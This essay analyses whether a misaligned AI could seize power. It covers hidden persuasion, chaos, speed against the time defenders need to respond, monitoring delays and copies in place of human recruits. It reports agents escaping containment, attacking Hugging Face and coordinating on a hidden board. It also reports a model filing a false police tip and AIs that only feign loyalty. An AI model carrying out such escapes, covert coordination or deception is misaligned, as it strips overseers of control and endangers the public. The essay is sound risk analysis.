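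Missed opportunities explain only part of the gap. If the hidden persuasion affected only the 60% who saw a mention, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.6), still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot was supposed to make its point in passing, at most once per conversation, and a passing remark is a weak form of argument. An AI that hides its intentions thus gives up much of its persuasive power, just as the helicopter planners gave up spare helicopters.

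Neither experiment shows that an AI could command people. Giving away part of a pound you have just received is easy and takes a few seconds. Keeping a power station running for a hostile AI would mean doing skilled work every day, ignoring government orders and perhaps risking prison. An effect that mostly disappears within months is a poor basis for that kind of loyalty. An AI could keep talking to its helpers, though, and neither experiment tested months of open persuasion. Nor did they test persuasion combined with pay or threats, which is how most organisations that do frightening things get people to cooperate. Past coup-makers needed soldiers to stay loyal for only a few hours, and often failed to achieve it.

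People can follow an AI's directions without liking it. Lee and Cotra discuss a society in which an AI makes all the decisions, tells people what to do through earpieces, and watches through cameras on their heads. Lee thinks this would be technically possible at least a decade before robots could replace the people, but he hopes nobody would put up with it.

### Could new technology remove the problem?

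Some people expect a very capable AI to skip most of this. Cotra finds it hard to rule out that AI systems would direct laboratory work leading to tiny machines that copy themselves, a little like bacteria, from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would make long supply chains unnecessary. This possibility is one reason her forecast is shorter than Lee's.

The best argument that this is possible is that living things already do it. A brain is a powerful computer that builds itself and runs on food. But we can't infer from this how quickly anyone could design an artificial version. Lee compares the problem to flight. People have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. He thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way, but that it might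 take decades and a completely different kind of technology.

There is no good estimate of how long the experiments would take. Some sceptics think even a superintelligence would need at least a year of work in the real world, and Lee's estimate of decades is also a guess. The sceptics' main reason is that AI learned games such as Go by playing itself millions of times, with each game using almost no time or materials, whereas a failed laboratory experiment uses up both, however fast the AI thinks. Better simulations would reduce the number of experiments, and running many at once would help when they don't depend on each other's results. But the AI would also need a laboratory, and people or robots to work in it, to develop the technology that was supposed to make them unnecessary.

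A less exotic suggestion is that an AI could start small. In this scenario, all the people are gone and one AI remains with a few robots, some solar panels and the world's abandoned computers. The electricity grid would fail within days or weeks, but solar panels can work for decades, and the robots could collect chips and spare parts. With no competitors, the AI could make chips by slower and simpler methods than today's factories use, and it might eventually rebuild an industrial economy. This is a reasonable argument that an AI could survive without people long before it could run a modern economy, but it assumes that nobody is left to interfere. While people are still around, an AI running on a few solar panels would be much weaker than the humans it was trying to defeat.

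A more practical objection is that an AI could prepare while everything still works. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that the post exaggerates AI's dependence on people by overlooking obvious partial solutions. The commenter suggests imagining how someone with as much influence as companies might soon give an AI, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology firm, could help an AI keep running without humans. A finance chief could order equipment and sign contracts, but could not buy a private version of the world's chip industry, and larger preparations would require more people to deliver and install the equipment.

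The quickest way for an AI to become less dependent on people may be to let them automate the work themselves. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to do this as fast as they can because it would save them time and money, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. If she is right, the need for human labor would protect people only while they remained cheaper or better than the machines, and a misaligned AI that understood this would have a good reason to wait.

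## What planning cannot foresee

An AI with plenty of time and equipment would still need to predict the results of its actions, and thinking harder doesn't always help with that. A brilliant burglar could work out by reasoning alone how to open an unfamiliar lock, but not whether the owner has come home early. Much of the friction in carrying out a plan comes from missing information like this. It may be missing because small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, because the facts exist only in somebody's head or in a particular place, or because opponents haven't yet decided what to do.

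### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos makes some predictions impossible even for an unlimited intellect. The paper responds to the French mathematician Laplace, who proposed in 1814 that a vast enough mind could calculate the whole future from the present position of everything and the forces acting on it. Such a mind would need perfect measurements, and every real instrument leaves some error.

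If the error starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If a forecast starts with an error of e₀ and the error doubles every T days, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after T × log₂(E/e₀) days. An error that doubles daily grows 1,024-fold in ten days, so measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, and measuring a million times more accurately extends it by about 20. Errors in real weather forecasts grow a little more slowly. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models, so a thousandfold improvement would add about two weeks.

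Pinball is much harder to predict. AI Impacts' *You can’t predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk after 12 bounces, and measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends this by about four bounces.

For weather, even the doubling formula may overestimate how far ahead we can forecast, because the smallest errors seem to grow fastest. If the last doubling takes a day, the one before it half a day, the one before that a quarter of a day, and so on, then all the doublings together take less than two days, however small the original error. Meteorologists have long used this kind of reasoning to explain why detailed forecasts seem limited to roughly two weeks.

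AI has made that limit look less certain. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast, an AI weather model, its best forecasts. Across 732 start times in 2020, using these conditions cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But they found the conditions by using the weather that followed, so no forecaster could have found them at the time. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), shows that adjusting GraphCast itself, without changing the starting conditions, improves the forecasts by a similar amount. Some of the gain in the first study therefore probably came from cancelling out the model's own mistakes.

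*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models don't reproduce the explosive growth of tiny errors, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four recent models. Surprisingly, Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this weakness helps the models forecast well. The training data leave out small, fast movements of air, so the models learn how those movements usually affect the larger weather without inheriting their errors. One model's forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days when it moved forward a day at a time, but for only two days when it moved forward an hour at a time.

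A forecaster can therefore sometimes do better by ignoring detail, and people should be careful about calling things impossible. AI weather models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, though one earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

A plan to seize power depends more on people than on weather, and much less is known about how chaotic people are. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is an open question. If it does, an AI would find it harder to control someone precisely for long. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example of a story this would make less plausible, in which an AI's remark changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation and so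 sets off a long chain of events that only the AI foresaw. Chaos is a much weaker objection to a story in which the AI simply pays people, since every employer relies on most of the staff turning up for their wages.

### Acting without a forecast

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this argument would also rule out human successes, yet humans build bridges and win wars in the same chaotic world. To show that an AI could do little better than humans, a sceptic would have to prove that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and nobody has done so.

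A planner without a forecast can choose a robust plan, meaning one that works across many possible outcomes. For example, a gardener who can't predict next month's rain can install a water tank. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would likewise look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

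If an AI can't predict which of five ways a government will respond, it must either gamble on one or prepare for all five. Preparing for all five makes the plan more robust but easier to detect, just as extra helicopters might have exposed the Iran rescue. Missing information therefore does more harm to a plan that has to stay hidden.

Another way to cope with unpredictability is to steer, which takes much less knowledge than prediction. If an error doubles every day but somebody brings it back to 1% each morning, it never gets above 2%. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its swings can be chaotic, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright without anyone having to forecast the swings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* adds that good control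 usually means avoiding situations that require genius.

But steering requires current information about a situation and a way to change it. An AI that runs a company's computers may have both. To steer a cabinet meeting, it would need to know what was happening in the room and have someone there willing to act for it.

### Facts that nobody has written down

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge, and that individual cleverness adds little. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. Much of the knowledge people inherit, such as the chip industry's know-how, isn't written down.

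Grace's best example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though one of them was John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any person to match what a whole society can do. Grace guesses, however, that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the argument applies mainly to a few AIs working alone, because a large population of them could build up its own stock of knowledge.

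Other sceptics doubt that more intelligence would speed up science very much. Researchers publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, without an obvious acceleration in progress. A common reply is that better scientists need fewer experiments because they know which ones are worth doing, and that an AI would need only one powerful technology that takes few experiments to develop. That is possible, but nobody can say in advance which technology it would be. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* finds a tension in a book that guesses a superintelligence would crack the secrets of DNA in under a week. The book also argues that AI systems are too complex for people to make them behave predictably, and living things are very complex too.

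Simulation can replace only some experience. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, but an ordinary computer would need to store about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, to write down the exact state of just 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction. So physicists use approximations and check them against real materials. A smarter system would find better approximations, but it would still have to check them.

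The most important facts an AI lacks when trying to seize power may be ordinary ones, such as which officer is on duty tonight or whether a minister has quarrelled with the army chief. It could learn these only by looking or asking, and the answers go out of date and may be false. In an essay in The New Atlantis, Elkus imagines a machine discovering that much of its data about people is bogus, because the internet is full of fake users and fake clicks. An AI with access to a ministry's email and payment records could check one source against another, so it need not be as isolated as Putin was in 2022. But it would know least about the people who had kept their plans offline, perhaps because they already distrusted it.

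### Opponents who adapt

People, unlike storms, change their plans when they learn what someone expects of them. In the essay's imagined simulation, people behave differently because of the system the machine builds to monitor and control them. Elkus also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when America's public health agencies, despite their experts and data, failed to get much of the public to wear masks. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the agencies had to openly persuade nearly everyone, while a plot might need only a few people. But an AI trying to govern a country afterwards would face a problem much closer to the agencies'.

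When both sides adapt, their improvements can cancel out. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before. But if only one side improves, nothing offsets its gains, and being slightly better than the opponent can be enough to win, however hard the contest is.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, make the most detailed case that an AI would have only a small advantage in long-term strategy. They argue that events become more uncertain the further ahead anyone looks, until sophisticated methods do no better than simple rules of thumb. They expect AI to make an excellent engineer, whose work others can test straight away, and a much less remarkable chief executive. Chess is a misleading comparison because a program can try a move, see what happens and return to the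 same position, which nobody can do in real life. METR's finding that agents do worse at work that calls for judgment fits this view.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the very top of the score range.

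Several readers disagreed with *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* in its Alignment Forum discussion. One pointed out that some chief executives consistently do better than others, and that a study using the same Swedish data had found that more able executives ran larger firms. The scores are weak evidence anyway, because a test soldiers take at 18 doesn't measure everything a clever system might be good at, such as negotiating or judging character.

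Another reader thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. Weather always stays within a certain range, so a forecast eventually becomes no better than the historical average. Money and technology have no such range on the scale that matters here, and both have grown for a long time. An AI that steadily gathered resources could therefore improve its position without knowing how it would later use them. This is the best reply to the essay, although gathering resources on a large scale also attracts rivals and regulators.

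A skilled player also doesn't need to foresee each move. In chess, the Elo rating system predicts a player's average score from the difference d between the two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above about 99%. The winner is therefore rarely in doubt, even though nobody can list the moves in advance. In games with more luck, the better player needs more rounds to win reliably. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 independent rounds, but still only a 55% chance in a single one. An AI would therefore benefit most from superior skill if its plan consisted of many small contests and could survive losing some of them, and least if everything depended on a single contest.

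Barak and Edelman add that the AI would face humans with their own AI tools, designed for short tasks. These could narrow the gap a great deal, provided they do what their users want. A commenter on the forum doubted that they always would, since people already struggle to get reliable results from chatbots. Another noted that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would choose a short, simple plan, such as breaking into computer networks. If the essay is right about long horizons, an AI would have a reason to act quickly.

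### Do first attempts have to fail?

Some sceptics argue that an AI's first attempt to take over the world would inevitably fail. They reason that nobody has done anything like it, so there is no record to learn from, and that every complicated plan contains mistakes that can only be found by trying it.

History doesn't support such a strong claim. The type of atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had never exploded before, and it worked. So did the first crewed Moon landing, in 1969. In both cases, engineers had tested most of the parts beforehand, and earlier Apollo crews had rehearsed everything up to the final descent. Even so, the computer raised alarms on the way down, and the lander was heading for a field of boulders that the planners hadn't foreseen. They had put a pilot on board, though, so Neil Armstrong could fly past the boulders to find a safe place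 to land.

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from the older Ariane 4 and couldn't handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The backup unit ran the same software and failed the same way. The engineers hadn't tested the system on the new flight path, and nobody could step in once it failed.

Unlike the Bay of Pigs invasion, none of these projects had an opponent trying to stop it. But unprecedented attempts against an opponent sometimes work too. No European had tried to conquer the Aztec Empire before Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. The next year, the Aztecs drove his men out of their capital, killing many of them. His first plan had failed, but he still had enough men and allies to make another, and he took the city in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of local allies.

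A first attempt's chance of success therefore depends on how much of it the planner can test beforehand and how much can go wrong before it is too late to recover. An AI could rehearse purely digital work in private. It could also test parts of a national takeover, such as whether certain officials take bribes, though each test might expose it. It could not test how every government on Earth would respond to an open bid for world power, because the first full trial would be the attempt itself. Being unable to test this lowers the chance of success, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't limit how much an AI could gain.

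The same reasoning applies to the people trying to stop the AI. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* examines the idea that if AIs ever become able to disempower everybody, humans will have to succeed on their first attempt when that point arrives. No one will have tested safeguards under those conditions either. A sceptic who thinks a takeover must fail because it is untested therefore has little reason to trust the safeguards.

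## Speed: acting before anyone responds

People can foil a plan only if they respond before it is finished, so one common argument is that a misaligned AI would win by being fast. AI models already write far faster than people type, and large numbers of them can work on one problem without holding meetings. If an AI could plan and coordinate hundreds of times faster than a government, it might gain control before officials had agreed on what was happening. It would also avoid a lot of friction, because secrets usually take time to leak and opponents take time to adapt.

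How well this works depends on how much of a plan an AI could speed up, and on how slow the response would be.

### How much of a plan can go faster?

A plan takes time because it involves thinking, communicating, physical work and waiting for people. An AI could think much faster than a human plotter, and AI systems could message each other almost instantly. But this speed wouldn't make a truck drive faster or a sleeping general answer a message before morning.

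In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps less than people expect. He was discussing computers with several processors, which can share some parts of a calculation but not others. Amdahl's law is

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that can be sped up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a plan would take people 100 days, 30 of them spent on physical work. If an AI does everything else 100 times faster, the other 70 days shrink to about 17 hours, but the plan still takes almost 31 days. The whole is only 3.3 times faster.

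The answer changes completely for a plan that is almost all digital:

| Share of the time an AI can speed up | If that share goes 100 times faster, a 100-day plan takes | If that share goes 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31 days | 30 days |
| 90% | 11 days | 10 days |
| 99% | 2 days | 1 day |
| 100% | 1 day | 14 minutes |

Thinking 10,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster saves less than a day in the first row, but in the last row it cuts the time from a day to about 15 minutes.

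Friction also matters more when everything else is quick. If a late delivery adds ten days to the physical work, the human plotters take 110 days instead of 100, which is 10% longer, while the AI takes 41 days instead of 31, which is about a third longer.

Amdahl's law assumes the plan stays the same and its parts happen one after another. An AI could think while the trucks are on the road, hire more trucks, or choose a plan that needs fewer of them, so the 3.3-fold speedup is not a firm limit. But more trucks are harder to hide, and the plans with the least physical work mostly give control of digital things. Misusing a company's accounts might be 99% digital. Taking over a state requires soldiers and officials to act, which took hours in past coups even after the preparation was done. Building machines to replace them would take much longer.

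### The race against the response

Defenders have to detect an attempt, decide what to do and then stop it. Let E be the time from the first step they could notice to the point where they can no longer undo the result. The AI wins the race if

E < D + C + S

where D is the time to detect the attempt, C is the time to decide and S is the time to stop it.

E can be much shorter than the whole plan, because thinking leaves few traces and some physical work looks like ordinary business. If a 31-day plan begins with 20 days of innocent-looking deliveries, defenders have only about 11 days to respond.

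An AI's speed advantage over human plotters changes the outcome only if defenders respond too slowly to stop the AI but quickly enough to stop the people. Suppose a digital plan would take people 100 days and an AI two days, and defenders could notice it from the start. Defenders who need a week to respond would stop the people but not the AI. If they could respond within three hours they would stop both, and if they needed four months they would stop neither.

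### How quickly AI companies notice and react

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. That delay includes both the time taken to notice the tip and the time taken to tell the police. The model's speed made no difference, because a person filling in the form by hand would also have finished long before anyone responded. But a single web form is easy to miss, and an attempt to seize something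 valuable would probably attract attention sooner.

Larger actions have gone unnoticed too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, over five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had by then been coordinating for months on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

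The dates suggest that OpenAI noticed a problem well before it understood it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that the company began a security response on 5 July, the day after an internal service that the agents had been misusing broke down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. If both dates are right, the company discovered the attack 15 days after it began responding.

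OpenAI detected its next escape much faster, but friction in its own response delayed the shutdown. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A month before the escape, OpenAI had announced that it would halt any process if staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

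In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's revised safeguards. They include a central system for stopping research jobs, which OpenAI's *Control Room* says can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output should also stop if the central system fails. If this system had been working in September, and someone had ordered a halt as soon as they saw the alert, the whole response would have taken less than 19 minutes instead of 168.

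Amdahl's law also limits how much the defenders can speed up. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but that would make almost no difference, because detection takes 15 minutes and checking the alert takes up to 30. The whole response takes up to about 46 minutes, which could be a long time if many agents are involved. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem, and that many agents do more than 7,000 hours of work in 46 minutes. The central system also covers only OpenAI's own research jobs, so it couldn't stop a model running on somebody else's computers.

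Companies can avoid most of the delay by letting software decide when to block an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. For attempts the program recognises, D + C + S is close to zero, so thinking faster would not help the AI. If the program misses an attempt, the response still has to wait until a person notices.

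An automatic stop also has to be right nearly all the time. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, there will be 1,000 false alarms a day. The company can let the monitor interrupt those 1,000 legitimate tasks, which may be tolerable for short tests but not for expensive training. Otherwise, it can have people check the alarms, which brings back the delay, or make the monitor less sensitive and miss more real attempts.

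Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that after the September escape it paused again until 1 October and stopped running its most capable models. This is encouraging evidence that a company will respond to a clear warning. But both pauses came after the agents had acted, and the September escape happened despite the improvements made during the first pause.

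### How governments might respond

A company can switch off its own computers without asking anyone. If an AI had spread to computers with many different owners, governments would have to coordinate the response. Governments can act quickly when the situation is obvious. In 2024, South Korea's parliament voted down martial law about two and a half hours after President Yoon announced it. But because he had announced it, nobody had to detect what was happening or work out who was responsible.

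*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise dominated by those problems. RAND, an American research institute, ran it four times in 2025, each time with 11 to 14 players acting as the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, including some who had held the kind of job they were playing. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

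The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are happening around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking control of factories.

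The players' advice depended mainly on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both. They also didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could organise a widespread shutdown. To find out what the AI was doing, the government would have to ask the companies that owned the affected networks. Many players thought that once the agents had spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

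Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, so a government that had prepared them could start before it identified the attacker. The players thought the United States had neither the plans nor the equipment to do so.

The exercise can't show how long a real government would take, or whether an AI could carry out such an attack, because RAND scripted both the week's delay and the agents' success. Elkus found the same fault in takeover stories, where only the humans face friction. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would spend their time arguing about.

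European officials lost time in similar ways. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The AI was not rogue, but the government still had to decide whether to act against a valuable system. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. A misaligned AI at an important national company could benefit from the same hesitation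 without persuading anyone.

Even a government that decides to act may take a long time to finish. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a player's account of a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to unplug every server, internationally. Locking everything down took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. Most of the players thought it would find a way to expand its power again, though an AI with only a few computers would have serious supply problems. Still, the game makes it plausible that S, which is 35 seconds for one company's research job, could be months for the world's computers.

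*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Delay could turn the first kind into the second. If the number of compromised machines doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week of debate.

Rushing is also dangerous. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they are meant to catch mistakes, such as retaliating against China for something an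 AI did.

Governments could settle some questions beforehand. The officials in the European exercises wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis. In the United States, a bill introduced in July 2026 would require developers to be able to shut down powerful AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. It was still in committee when the commentator Alex Goryachev described it. A law like this could make the decision faster, but somebody would still have to notice and understand the incident.

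AI can help people notice an attempt to seize power. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that AI lets defenders detect intrusions and repair weaknesses on a previously impossible scale, but also speeds up attacks. It also says defenders currently have an advantage that may not last. Automated defences matter most against an attempt to take over one company's computers, because an AI could finish it while people were still checking the alert. An attempt to take over a state would leave people more time, because it would depend on physical work and officials that an AI can't hurry. Those extra days or weeks would help only if somebody spotted the preparations and could persuade a government to act.

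## Copies in place of recruits

Acting quickly doesn't help an AI much if its plan needs a colonel to change sides, but copying itself might let it do without the colonel. People who plot to seize power have to find accomplices, teach them what to do, pay or inspire them, and hope none of them has second thoughts. A trained AI model is a computer file, so anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their chips will hold.

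Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that copying AIs would make it much easier to staff a research project. New copies can all start with the same abilities and notes, so nobody has to spend years educating them, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) adds that agents can share a long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organisations. These advantages would be at least as useful to a misaligned AI trying to seize power as to a research director.

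### Soldiers who might refuse

Even dictators rely on other people, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Soldiers carry the weapons, civil servants carry out the orders, and workers keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, as the South Korean troops did in effect when they never dragged the lawmakers out of parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. If machines replaced those people and obeyed one leader, the check would disappear.

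They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly insist that the AI systems in the army or the government obey the leader personally. An executive at an AI company could have its systems built with a hidden loyalty that they would carry into any institution that used them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to outplan everybody else.

Established democracies rarely have coups or even coup attempts. The paper attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. This fits Singh's account of coups as coordination games, since nobody joins if nobody expects anyone else to. The protection therefore depends on what soldiers believe. A country that replaced its soldiers with machines would lose that protection, however old its constitution was, unless it built something similar into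 the machines. It could lose the protection without replacing all of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

Automation would also help the new rulers stay in power. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the rulers could eventually replace even their own supporters. Such a regime could be much harder to remove than the juntas in the coup records, some of which fell within weeks.

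Forethought's argument depends on machines that don't exist yet: AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like strategy and weapons development, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The difficulty of building good robots is therefore an objection, but a weaker one than it was for an AI that had to run a whole economy, because robots that broke down after a week could still carry out a coup that took one night.

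It also matters whom the machines obey. The authors don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they recommend training them to follow the law, spreading control of military systems among several people, and buying from several independent suppliers. A machine that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But the authors worry that a war or other crisis would lead governments to deploy the machines before anyone had settled these questions.

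### From human plotters to a misaligned AI

The report is about human plotters, such as heads of state, military officials and AI company executives, and doesn't forecast what a misaligned AI would do. Its authors think the danger exists whether or not developers learn to control an AI's goals. They mention one mixed case, in which someone stages a coup using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. Such a coup might succeed until the AI systems seized power themselves.

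Their central point still applies to a misaligned AI. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, neither a president nor an AI plotting to seize power has to win those people over. But an AI can't get the machines into position the way human plotters can. A president can press the army to buy robots and, as its commander, has a respectable reason for wanting them to obey. A chief executive can demand unmonitored access to the company's best AI. An AI holds no such office, so it would have to wait for people to give AI systems these jobs for their own reasons, or work through a leader who wrongly believed that the machines were loyal.

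A human plotter also has to get someone to build hidden loyalties into the AI, which the authors thought would be very difficult to do unnoticed with the AI of 2025. A misaligned AI would not need this step, because its unwanted goals would arise by accident in training. But no designer would be making sure that an accidental goal stays the same in every copy.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

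Thousands of copies help only if they can work together, and the best evidence that they can comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved in September that it could, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

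The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, for every message sent. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, each sent a message about once every 20 minutes. They therefore seem to have spent most of their time working separately.

People also did some of the organising. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and moved agents over from other problems once this one looked promising. They then used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. So the result is strong evidence that thousands of copies can cooperate, but weaker evidence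 that they could organise themselves. Agents can do some of their own organising, as those that attacked Hugging Face did on their own message board.

Work on a proof is unusually easy to coordinate. Some groups tried to show that smooth flows always stay smooth while others tried to show the opposite, and effort spent on the wrong side wasted only computing time. One correct proof among thousands of bad ideas was enough. Once the agents had an argument, an AI model spent 17 hours turning it into a form that Lean, a program that checks proofs, could verify, so nobody had to trust an agent's claim that it was correct.

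In an attempt to take over a state, ten thousand agents could guess whether a general would stand aside, but no program could check their guesses. They would find out only when the general acted, and by then the agents that had guessed wrong might have given the plan away.

### When more agents get in the way

Experiments on ordinary tasks show that teams of agents can do much better or much worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In others, they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

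| Type of task | Best team compared with a single agent | Worst team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | −39% | −70% |

A sixth type, running a computer by typed commands, gave mixed results. Financial analysis suited teams because agents could search different sources at the same time. The planning tasks, set in Minecraft, had steps that had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, and spent much of its budget on messages about a job that needed only one of them. Extra agents also tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45%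 of the time.

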